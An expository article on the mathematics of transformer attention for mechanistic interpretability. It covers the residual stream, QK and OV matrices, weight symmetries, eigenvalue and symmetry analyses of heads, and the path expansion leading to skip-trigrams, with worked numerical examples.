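# Mathematical frameworks for analysing transformer attention in mechanistic interpretability

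## How attention works inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation a neural network performs, based on its weights and internal activity. Researchers usually study transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models. Much of the difficulty lies in attention, which moves information from one position in a text to another. Engineers write attention in a form that runs fast on their hardware. To understand a trained model, researchers rewrite attention in mathematically equivalent or nearly equivalent forms that make the computation's separate functions easier to tell apart.

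In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare interpreting a transformer to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much later work on attention takes its terms from this paper. Elhage and her co-authors looked for circuits, sets of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation, in very small models with one or two layers of attention and little else. They claim little novelty for the algebra, since most of the identities were already known. The precedent they single out is *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which had written the output of a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths through the heads. Dong and his co-authors used that sum to prove a result about what attention can express, while Elhage and her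 co-authors used the same kind of algebra to interpret trained models.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models). The token at position $i$ enters as a one-hot vector $t_i$, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a vector of $d_{model}$ numbers, typically hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into logits, one number for every vocabulary entry. A softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides them by their total, converts them into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the weights to give a high probability to the token that actually came next, at every position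 in the text at once.

A transformer has two kinds of layers between its input and output. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. Without attention, the prediction at a position could depend only on the token at that position.

Each layer adds its output to a running vector, and this running vector is the residual stream. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before layer $\ell$, and $F^{\ell}$ is whatever the layer computes, then

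$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + F^{\ell}(x^{\ell})_i .$$

Unrolling this from the first layer to the last gives

$$x_i^{L} = W_E t_i + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F^{\ell}(x^{\ell})_i .$$

The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the output of every layer. Since $W_U$ is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term from the embedding and one from each layer, if we ignore the normalisation step that most models apply before unembedding. Most of what later analyses do with attention depends on this decomposition.

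Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. The channel is crowded because an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model of 50 such blocks, there are 100 neurons upstream and 100 downstream for each dimension. An attention head avoids some of the crowding because it reads from and writes to small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

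The addition also affects whether the network works at all. Dong and colleagues proved that, without the addition or MLPs, stacked attention layers can drive the vectors at all positions towards the same vector, at a rate doubly exponential in the number of layers. Their bound holds under a condition on the size of the weights, but in their experiments the collapse was more widespread than the bound guarantees.

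Some recent transformers do not use the plain sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) analyses models with hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones and use learned matrices to set how each layer reads from, writes to and mixes them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four such streams, where the mixing weights depend on the token. One can still unroll such a model into contributions from its layers, but the coefficients on those contributions vary with the input. The formulas below assume a single stream.

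### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. In most of the 2021 models, a layer had 12 heads, each working with vectors of $d_{head} = 64$ numbers, so $d_{model} = 12 \times 64 = 768$. Each head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ map the residual stream down to $d_{head}$ dimensions, and $W_O$ maps back up to $d_{model}$.

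The head first computes three short vectors at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

These are the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what the head at position $i$ responds to, the key encodes the information at position $i$ that queries are matched against, and the value is what other positions receive if they attend to position $i$.

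The head then compares the query at one position with the key at another. The position that attends is the query position, $i$, and the position attended to is the key position, $j$. Their attention score is the scaled dot product

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{T} k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} .$$

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{64}$ keeps them in a workable range. A dot product that sums 64 independent terms of unit variance has a standard deviation of 8, and the division brings it back to 1. The 2021 framework safely omits this factor because it can be folded into $W_Q$.

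Next comes the causal mask. The model has to predict each token from what precedes it, so a position must not receive information from later ones. In practice the code adds minus infinity to $s_{ij}$ wherever $j > i$. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad (j \le i), \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad (j > i).$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Its entries are never negative and each row sums to one. If the third position of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third positions, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, regardless of which token comes fourth.

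With these weights the head averages the values, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i .$$

In the example, $r_3 = 0.67\,v_1 + 0.09\,v_2 + 0.24\,v_3$. The vector $h(x)_i$ is the head's output at position $i$.

### Why the heads of a layer simply add

Textbooks and code usually present the last step differently. They stack the result vectors of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, which looks as if the heads were being blended. Elhage and colleagues show that nothing of the kind happens. Cut the large matrix into vertical blocks, one for each head, and multiply out:

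$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots & W_O^{H} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1} \\ r_i^{2} \\ \vdots \\ r_i^{H} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_i^{1} + W_O^{2} r_i^{2} + \cdots + W_O^{H} r_i^{H} .$$

Each block of the output matrix multiplies only its own head's result, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of the outputs the heads would produce if each ran alone with its own output matrix. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication is faster than many small ones.

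Because of this identity, "what head 5 wrote" refers to a definite vector. Heads in later layers still depend on earlier ones, because they compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the earlier heads' outputs. Many models also add a bias vector after the output matrix. This vector belongs to the layer as a whole, and any way of dividing it among the heads is arbitrary.

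### Which vectors have preferred axes

Examining a model's internal vector one coordinate at a time makes sense when the vector has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single coordinates. Token vectors have one by construction, since each coordinate stands for one vocabulary entry. Attention patterns do too, since each entry $A_{ij}$ belongs to a specific pair of positions. The hidden neurons of an MLP also have one because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

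We can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes. For any rotation matrix $R$, we can replace every $x_i$ by $R x_i$, multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and multiply each matrix $W$ that reads from it by $R^{T}$ on the right. Then $(W R^{T})(R x_i) = W x_i$, so every query, key, value and logit is unchanged, although the coordinates of the stream are different. We therefore can't infer from the model's behaviour what an individual coordinate, such as the 300th, means.

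In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a model of 200 million parameters, after simplifying its normalisation step, the one operation in the forward pass that depends slightly on the axes. The test loss, about 3.02, barely changed. Yet the trained weights seemed to favour particular axes. In the model with standard normalisation, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values, whereas random directions would have spread such values thinly over all coordinates. The effect remained with simplified normalisation, and their experiments also gave evidence against rounding error as the cause. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its step for each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written. They suspected Adam was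 the cause but did not claim to have proved it.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports the suspicion, at least about the training algorithm. In a matrix-fitting experiment, plain gradient descent gave the same answer before and after a general rotation, up to rounding, while Adam's answer changed by about a third of its size. So "no preferred axes" describes the function the network computes, and training may still produce structure tied to particular coordinates.

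Queries, keys and values allow even more freedom, because each head uses them only in pairs. For any invertible matrix $S$ of size $d_{head}$, replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-T} W_K$, where $S^{-T}$ is the transposed inverse. The new dot product is

$$(S q_i)^{T} (S^{-T} k_j) = q_i^{T} S^{T} S^{-T} k_j = q_i^{T} k_j ,$$

and every attention score is what it was. Likewise one can replace $W_V$ by $T W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O T^{-1}$ for any invertible $T$. (Some position encodings restrict the first freedom, though not the second.)

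This matters to anyone who measures a head through one of its matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses the simplest case, multiplying a head's query matrix by a constant and dividing its key matrix by the same constant. The predictions stay the same, but one matrix's gradient shrinks and the other's grows. Engineers use these gradients to rank heads by importance, so the ranking can depend on how the weights are written down. In one test on a sentiment classifier, the pruning choices for two such versions of the same model differed in 4 of 22 heads. After pruning, one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

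All these changes preserve the products $W_Q^{T} W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove a converse for an attention layer without position encodings. If the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product, the changes by $S$ and $T$ are the only small weight changes that preserve the layer's function. Under these conditions, the function locally determines the products but not their separate factors.

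Analysts therefore multiply the matrices together before interpreting them, forming the QK matrix and the OV matrix. These products remove the arbitrary axes of queries, keys and values but keep those of the residual stream. Further multiplication can remove those too, giving a matrix whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens. The products are too large to be an efficient way to run a model. At the sizes above, a QK matrix has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 in total.

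### Features and sparse autoencoders

Tokens are not the only possible meeting point. Researchers also look for features, directions in activation space that are active on a recognisable kind of input, such as text in a given language or the name of a place. No axis marks these directions out, and a model may well use more of them than it has dimensions, which can work as long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites an activation vector as

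$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k , \qquad f_k(x) \ge 0 ,$$

where the $d_k$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, $f_k(x)$ is the strength of feature $k$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the amount of feature activity, so that for any one input nearly all the $f_k$ are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The sign in the formula is "approximately equal" for a reason: an SAE leaves an error behind, and any account of attention in terms of its features inherits that error.

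### Notation

Vectors are columns, and matrices act from the left. Many papers, including Kim's and Dong's, write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of products, so Kim's $W_Q W_K^{T}$ is $W_Q^{T} W_K$ here. Elhage et al. call the query position the destination and the key position the source. The formulas omit biases, since the weights can always include them if the input has an extra coordinate equal to 1. For now, they also omit layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. A superscript $h$ marks the head where there is more than one.

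| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $t_i$ | $n_{vocab}$ | one-hot vector of the token at position $i$ |
| $W_E$ | $d_{model} \times n_{vocab}$ | embedding matrix |
| $W_U$ | $n_{vocab} \times d_{model}$ | unembedding matrix |
| $x_i$ | $d_{model}$ | residual stream at position $i$ |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{head} \times d_{model}$ | query, key and value matrices of a head |
| $W_O$ | $d_{model} \times d_{head}$ | output matrix of a head |
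| $q_i, k_i, v_i$ | $d_{head}$ | query, key and value at position $i$ |
| $s_{ij}$ | one number | attention score for query position $i$ and key position $j$ |
| $A$ | $n_{context} \times n_{context}$ | attention pattern; each row sums to one |
| $r_i$ | $d_{head}$ | weighted sum of values for query position $i$ |
| $h(x)_i$ | $d_{model}$ | output of the head at position $i$ |
| $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$ | $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ | QK matrix |
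| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ | OV matrix |

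## Each head as two matrices

Once a head has its attention pattern, three steps remain. It computes a value at every position, averages the values with the weights in the pattern, and maps the averages back to the residual stream. Each step is a matrix multiplication, and Elhage and colleagues collapse all three into one:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\, x .$$

The attention pattern $A$ determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it reads from each position and what it writes. A separate matrix, $W_{QK}$, produces the scores from which $A$ is computed.

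### From three steps to one

Think of the residual stream as a table with one row for each position and one column for each dimension. $W_V$ and $W_O$ work on one row at a time and treat every row alike. $A$ works across rows, replacing each row with a weighted average of that row and the ones above it. The tensor product $A \otimes W$ stands for doing both:

$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j .$$

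One can also stack the vectors of all positions into one long vector. Then $A \otimes W$ is an ordinary block matrix, with $A_{ij}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For a text of 2,048 tokens and a stream of 768 dimensions, this matrix would have about 2.5 trillion entries, so nobody builds it.

Using an identity matrix for whichever side a step leaves alone, the three steps are

$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\; x .$$

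The mixed-product rule simplifies this:

$$(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD .$$

In words, work across positions and work on each vector don't interfere, so we can collect each kind separately. To check the rule, multiply out the blocks on the left. The block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\sum_m A_{im} B\, C_{mj} D$. Since $A_{im}$ and $C_{mj}$ are single numbers, they can move past the matrices, which leaves $(AC)_{ij}\, BD$. Using the rule twice gives

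$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id}\, A\, \mathrm{Id}) \otimes (W_O\, \mathrm{Id}\, W_V)\; x = (A \otimes W_{OV})\, x .$$

The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, which is the same whether the head averages the vectors $x_j$ before or after applying $W_{OV}$.

The residual stream fits the same notation. A whole attention layer, including the addition, is

$$x \;\mapsto\; \Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\, x ,$$

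as if the stream were one more head that attends only to its own position and copies everything. Elhage and colleagues also point out a link to convolutions, the standard operation in image networks. A convolution applies one fixed matrix to the vector one position back, another to the vector two positions back, and so on, and adds the results. That is a sum of terms $A^v \otimes W_v$ in which $A^v$ always puts its full weight $v$ positions back. Attention generalises this by letting the pattern depend on the text.

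### The score as a bilinear form

The attention score simplifies in a similar way. With the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$ folded into $W_Q$,

$$s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

Queries and keys have dropped out, and the score depends only on the two residual stream vectors and one matrix. A function of this kind is a bilinear form: if we hold either vector fixed, it is linear in the other. If $x_i$ is a sum of parts $u_a$ and $x_j$ is a sum of parts $w_b$, then

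$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^T\, W_{QK}\, w_b .$$

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, so, again ignoring normalisation, each attention score is exactly a sum of contributions from pairs of these terms.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) describes $W_{QK}$ as an alternative metric on the embedding space, a learned way of measuring how well two vectors match. It also notes that the comparison is limited, because an ordinary inner product gives the same number in either order and is positive for any nonzero vector with itself, while $W_{QK}$ guarantees neither. A head can therefore give a high score from $x$ to $y$ and a score of zero from $y$ to $x$.

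### A head with numbers

Take three tokens, a, b and c, embedded as the unit vectors $(1,0,0)^T$, $(0,1,0)^T$ and $(0,0,1)^T$. The head has dimension 1, so each of its weight matrices is a single row or column:

$$W_Q = (0,0,2), \quad W_K = (2,0,0), \quad W_V = (1,0,0), \quad W_O = (0,1,0)^T .$$

The query is 2 for c and 0 for the other tokens. The key is 2 for a and 0 for the others, and the value is 1 for a and 0 for the others. The two products are

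$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

In $W_{QK}$, rows correspond to the query position and columns to the key position, so the 4 is the score when c attends to a. In $W_{OV}$, columns correspond to what the head reads and rows to what it writes, so the 1 means "read a, write b". We can read the entries as tokens here only because each token has its own coordinate. In a real model, we would also have to multiply by the embedding and unembedding matrices.

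On the sequence a b c, the score from the third position to the first is 4 and all other scores are 0. Softmax over the third row gives the first position a weight of $e^4/(e^4+1+1) = 54.6/56.6 \approx 0.965$. The full pattern is

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.965 & 0.018 & 0.018 \end{pmatrix} .$$

$W_{OV}$ maps a to b and maps both b and c to zero, so the head writes 1, 0.5 and 0.965 in direction b at the first, second and third positions. The output is largest at the first position, where $W_{QK}$ has no influence because the causal mask lets that position attend only to itself.

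### Holding the pattern fixed

The formula $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$ is not linear in $x$, because $A$ depends on $x$ through the scores and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. On the first run we record every head's attention pattern, and on the second we use the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Each head is then a fixed linear map, and in a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

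On the recorded text, the frozen model returns exactly the original's output, and any split of that output into parts adds up exactly. Its predictions for other inputs can be wrong. In the example, if we halve the first vector from $(1,0,0)^T$ to $(0.5,0,0)^T$, the frozen head's output at the third position also halves, from 0.965 to 0.482. The real head's score falls from 4 to 2 and its weight to 0.787, so it writes 0.393. If we instead keep the original first vector and change the third token from c to b, the frozen head still writes 0.965, while the real head's scores are all zero, so it spreads its attention evenly and writes 0.333.

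Freezing therefore works well for finding what a head's output consists of on a given text, but explaining why the head attended where it did requires $W_{QK}$. Elhage and colleagues use the two runs to justify studying the two matrices separately. $W_{QK}$ sets the pattern recorded on the first run, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes once that pattern is fixed. Both matrices act on the same residual stream, though, so a change upstream usually affects the pattern and the values together.

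### What a head can read and write

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ have as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but each is the product of two smaller matrices whose shared dimension is $d_{head}$. Their rank, the number of independent directions they act on, is therefore at most $d_{head}$. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads, at least 704 dimensions of the vector at the key position have no effect on a head's scores. The same is true of the vector at the query position. At least 704 dimensions also have no effect on the head's values, though the dimensions without effect can differ in each case.

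The singular value decomposition lists the directions a head does use. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T , \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 ,$$

where the $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the $u_k$. The head measures how far $x_j$ extends along $v_k$, multiplies by $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $v_k$ with nonzero $\sigma_k$ span the read subspace, and the corresponding $u_k$ span the write subspace. The same decomposition of $W_{QK}$, with its own vectors and singular values, gives

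$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j) ,$$

so each piece matches one direction at the query position with one direction at the key position. The example head has one piece in each matrix. Its QK matrix matches c with a at strength 4, and its OV matrix reads a and writes b at strength 1. Some later methods use these directions to trace signals from one head to another.

Most heads in trained models are far from this simple. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined the QK matrices of 9,512 heads from 14 language models with head dimensions between 64 and 128. O'Desky counted the directions that matter using the participation ratio, $(\sum_k \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^4$, which is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and $d_{head}$ if all $d_{head}$ singular values are equal. The median was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads fell below 2. Low rank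 makes a head small compared with the residual stream, but a head typically still has dozens of directions to explain.

The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ measure only how much of a direction the head writes back to that same direction. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to their own position and whose $W_{OV}$ has large negative eigenvalues. Such a head adds a negative copy of what is already in the residual stream, and they suggest it may delete information. The example head does move information, but its eigenvalues are all zero because it reads one direction and writes another.

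$W_O W_V$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_O$, so they can be computed from the smaller matrix. The singular values of the two products can differ. In the example, $W_V W_O$ is the number 0, while $W_{OV}$ has a singular value of 1.

### Many weights for one head

As shown earlier, replacing $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-T} W_K$, for any invertible $M$, leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. In the example, $W_Q = (0,0,1)$ and $W_K = (4,0,0)$ give the same head as before, so the strength of the match can't be attributed to the query or the key separately. For a head of dimension 64, $M$ has 4,096 free entries, so the 98,304 entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give $W_{QK}$ only 94,208 degrees of freedom.

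$M W_Q$ has different rows from $W_Q$, but they span the same subspace, so it is meaningful to talk about the directions the query depends on, but not about its individual coordinates. An analyst who needs separate factors can take them from the singular value decomposition, using $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,u_k^T$ as the rows of the query matrix and $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,v_k^T$ as the rows of the key matrix. This choice still leaves some freedom if two singular values are equal.

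### Absorbing biases with one more dimension

Many models add constant vectors to the queries and keys, and the score then has four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K\, x_j + b_Q^T b_K .$$

Only the leading term is bilinear. Two terms are linear in one of the vectors, and the last is constant. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every residual stream vector brings back a single bilinear form:

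$$s_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}^{T} \begin{pmatrix} W_{QK} & W_Q^T b_K \\ b_Q^T W_K & b_Q^T b_K \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Mathematicians call this step homogenisation. Adding the biases to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as an extra column leaves the inner dimension of their product at $d_{head}$, so the enlarged matrix still has rank at most $d_{head}$.

O'Desky applies the enlarged matrix to models that add a position vector $p_i$ to the input of the queries and keys. In these models, $W_Q p_i$ and $W_K p_j$ replace the biases, so the matrix's outer row and column depend on the two positions, but its central block $W_{QK}$ does not. O'Desky proves that a bilinear model with one more dimension can reproduce any single-head transformer of this type exactly. The value maps and the MLP write nothing to the extra coordinate, so it stays at 1 from layer to layer.

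The four terms are also unique. Setting both vectors to zero leaves the constant, setting only one to zero and subtracting the constant gives each linear term, and the remainder is the bilinear term. Every head therefore has a definite $W_{QK}$ to compare across models, even if its scores contain other terms. The enlarged matrix is less suitable for comparison because the size of the added coordinate is arbitrary. If we append 10 instead of 1 and divide the biases by 10, the scores don't change, but the singular values of the enlarged matrix generally do.

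A bias on the values is simpler because each row of $A$ sums to one, so the bias adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, at every position regardless of the attention pattern.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$W_{QK} = S + T, \qquad S = \tfrac12 (W_{QK} + W_{QK}^T), \qquad T = \tfrac12 (W_{QK} - W_{QK}^T) .$$

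$S$ contributes the same amount to the score from $x$ to $y$ as to the score from $y$ to $x$. The contribution of $T$ changes sign when the two swap places, and it is zero when a vector meets itself. For the example head,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The symmetric and antisymmetric parts add up to 4 from c to a and cancel from a to c. A rule that works in only one direction therefore needs equal amounts of both parts. The squared entries of $S$ sum to 8 and those of $W_{QK}$ to 16, so the symmetric share is one half. A large random matrix also has a share of about one half, so only a departure from that value suggests a preference for one part over the other.

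Saponati and colleagues argue that the training task shapes this split. Encoder models such as BERT learn to fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides, whereas decoder models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token. The derivative of $s_{ij}$ with respect to $W_{QK}$ is the matrix $x_i x_j^T$, so a training step adds a weighted sum of such matrices, with a weight $\beta_{ij}$ that depends on how position $j$ affects the prediction at $i$. If training uses each position to predict the other, the pair contributes

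$$\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^T + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^T ,$$

which is nearly symmetric if the two weights are close. In a decoder only one of these terms occurs. Saponati and colleagues conclude that decoder training should instead produce a few columns of $W_{QK}$ with unusually large norms.

The derivation simplifies by leaving out the softmax and assuming that $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ are similar. Real encoder training also masks only 15% to 30% of the tokens, so few pairs predict each other. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric.

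They then measured trained models with two scores. The symmetry score rises with the symmetric share and is zero when the parts are equally large. The directionality score compares the total norm of unusually large rows with that of unusually large columns, and negative values mean that columns dominate. These are some of the medians across layers:

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
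|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked tokens | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | masked tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The difference in symmetry is large for most models, though ModernBERT is close to GPT-2. The absolute values are harder to interpret. Saponati and colleagues state a range from −1 to 1, but their printed formula, $2(\|S\|^2 - \|T\|^2)/\|W_{QK}\|^2$, gives 2 for a fully symmetric matrix. They also sum the QK matrices of all heads in a layer before measuring symmetry. No head computes with that sum, and opposite tendencies in different heads can cancel out.

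The evidence on directionality is weaker. BERT-tiny, an encoder, scores higher for column dominance than any decoder listed. This score also depends on the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream changes neither the symmetry score nor the model's behaviour, but it can spread one large column over many. Dominant columns may therefore reflect the coordinates training happened to favour and reveal little about what the heads compute.

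Saponati and colleagues initialised encoders with symmetric QK matrices. On Wikipedia text, 4-layer models initialised this way had a final loss of 0.812, compared with 0.984 for ordinary models, and reached the ordinary models' final loss in 73% fewer epochs. With 12 layers the reduction was 20%, and on a smaller dataset of online comments there was none. They obtained symmetry by setting $W_K = W_Q$, which also makes every vector's score with itself zero or positive at the start of training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the symmetry or the non-negative self-scores helped.

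O'Desky measured individual heads, all in decoders. For models with rotary position encodings, where the bilinear form changes with the distance between positions, O'Desky used the form at distance zero. In each of the 14 models, between 76% and 99% of heads had a symmetric share above the random baseline of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2 d_{model}}$. The argument from two-way prediction doesn't apply to decoders, and O'Desky lists their preference for symmetry as unexplained.

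A more striking regularity turned out to have nothing to do with training. In every head, $S$ had exactly $d_{head}$ positive and $d_{head}$ negative eigenvalues. We can see why from the score of a vector with itself, to which only $S$ contributes:

$$x^T S\, x = q^T k = \tfrac14 \|q + k\|^2 - \tfrac14 \|q - k\|^2 .$$

If the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all linearly independent, then $q+k$ and $q-k$ provide $d_{head}$ independent squares with a plus sign and $d_{head}$ with a minus sign, so $d_{head}$ eigenvalues are positive and $d_{head}$ are negative. The example head has one of each, 2 and −2. O'Desky uses the theorem to correct Migliarini's earlier analysis of a GPT-2 head, which counted 33 negative eigenvalues out of 64 and linked them to the head's tendency to suppress itself. Migliarini had counted only the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value, and the head has 64 positive and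 64 negative ones.

Training affects how large the eigenvalues are. O'Desky sorted the positive eigenvalues and the absolute values of the negative ones into two lists and compared them entry by entry. The positive eigenvalues were larger in 57.4% of heads, the negative ones had larger absolute values in 14.1%, and the rest were close to even. In heads where the positive eigenvalues are larger, a vector tends to score positively with itself. The proportions vary by model family. The positive eigenvalues were larger in 71% to 79% of heads in the OPT models but in only 23% to 30% in the two BLOOM models.

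O'Desky also combined these comparisons with the size of $T$ into a profile of each head. In 13 of the 14 models, the profiles cluster near those of matrices that, like the example head, have only one singular piece, although the models' heads typically use dozens. O'Desky can only partly explain this clustering.

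## Reading the two matrices in terms of tokens

The rows and columns of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no individual meanings we can look up. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied these matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices, so that each row and column of the results corresponds to a token, whose meaning we can look up. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the results are exact apart from position and normalisation. In deeper models they are only approximations, but researchers have still learned a good deal from them.

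### Expanding a one-layer model

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, applies its attention layer and unembeds the result. In the tensor notation used above, it is a product of three factors acting on the tokens:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum, with one term for each route from input to output:

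$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) .$$

This is the path expansion of the model. For a single position it reads

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j .$$

The term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ is the direct path, on which a token goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It carries nothing from other positions, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one. In a model with no attention layers it is the only term, and it can at best approximate the log-probabilities of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). In larger models it covers whatever bigram statistics the other terms don't capture. Elhage and colleagues found that these are often the ones no grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Despite its name, the unembedding $W_U$ should not be the inverse of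 $W_E$, because the direct path would then predict the current token again.

Each head contributes a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which we can call its OV table. The column for a key token lists how much the head would change the logit of every possible next token if it put all its attention on that key token. The attention scores have a table too. Substituting $x_i = W_E t_i$ into the bilinear form gives

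$$s_{ij} = t_i^T \big(W_E^T W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j ,$$

so the QK table $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ has a row for each query token and a column for each key token. The 2021 models also add position information to the queries and keys, and a few of their heads attend mainly by relative position. The QK table doesn't describe those heads.

### Skip-trigrams

The QK table determines how strongly the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and the OV table determines how attending to A affects the prediction of C as the next token. Combining an entry from each table for the same key token A gives the rule that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, C becomes more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern, "A … B, then C", a skip-trigram.

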